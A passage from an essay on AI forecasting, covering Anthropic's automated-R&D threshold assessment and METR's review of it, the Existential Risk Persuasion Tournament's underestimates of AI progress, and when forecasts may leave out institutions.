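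The company also plays a large part in judging its own progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly twice the fastest pace before AI contributed much to the research. In early November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The company said only that it "may imminently" do so. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk.

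### When forecasters were too cautious

People who study obstacles may come to doubt that anything will happen quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with very good records on earlier questions) made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

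| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were not independent, since faster progress in general made each more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would give all four together a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts' figures about one in 500. Both groups probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected every answer. Even distinguished specialists can make this mistake. According to DeepTech, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated in October 2026 that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050.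 Alpöge announced the proof a month later.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Those machines have to be financed and built, whereas a developer needs only a benchmark to produce a test score. This fits the view that forecasters underestimate both capabilities and the influence of institutions, but a few questions can't establish it, especially since the institute singled them out as surprises.

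The tournament gives no general reason to trust bold forecasters. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of past trends. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

A mistake about capability makes the final forecast wrong. In the example of legal documents, the effect had a probability of 0.325 if AI became accurate enough. A forecaster who mistakenly gave that capability a probability of only 0.1 would put the overall probability of the effect at about 0.03, and careful interviews with judges and insurers would not correct the error.

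### When a capability-only forecast is reasonable

A forecaster can leave institutions out if, once AI has the capability, an effect is about equally likely whatever they do. The error from leaving them out can't be larger than the gap between the effect's highest and lowest probabilities under the different courses institutions might take. For unsupervised review of legal documents, those probabilities ran from 0.05 to 0.8, so the error could be as large as 0.75. The gap is close to zero for a computer-checked proof, because once a company has published it, the theorem is established under any university policy.

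A forecaster can also leave institutions out when they are almost certain to act in one particular way. Competition can justify this, but only if the advantage is large and arrives quickly, nothing else provides it, rivals can copy it, and no authority can change the rules in time. To argue that each condition holds, the forecaster has to think about institutions in some detail. Dafoe's mechanism comes closest to meeting the conditions when rival states are arming themselves, and is further from meeting them when hospitals share a regulator.

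The forecast should also give a date and specify whether one developer can produce the effect alone or most of society must take part. It can leave out investors, chip supply and the developer's own directors only if it starts from a capability that already exists. One can reasonably predict from capability alone that mathematicians will soon have more computer-checked proofs than they can read, but a forecast of how many mathematicians universities will employ in 2035 must also account for what the universities decide.
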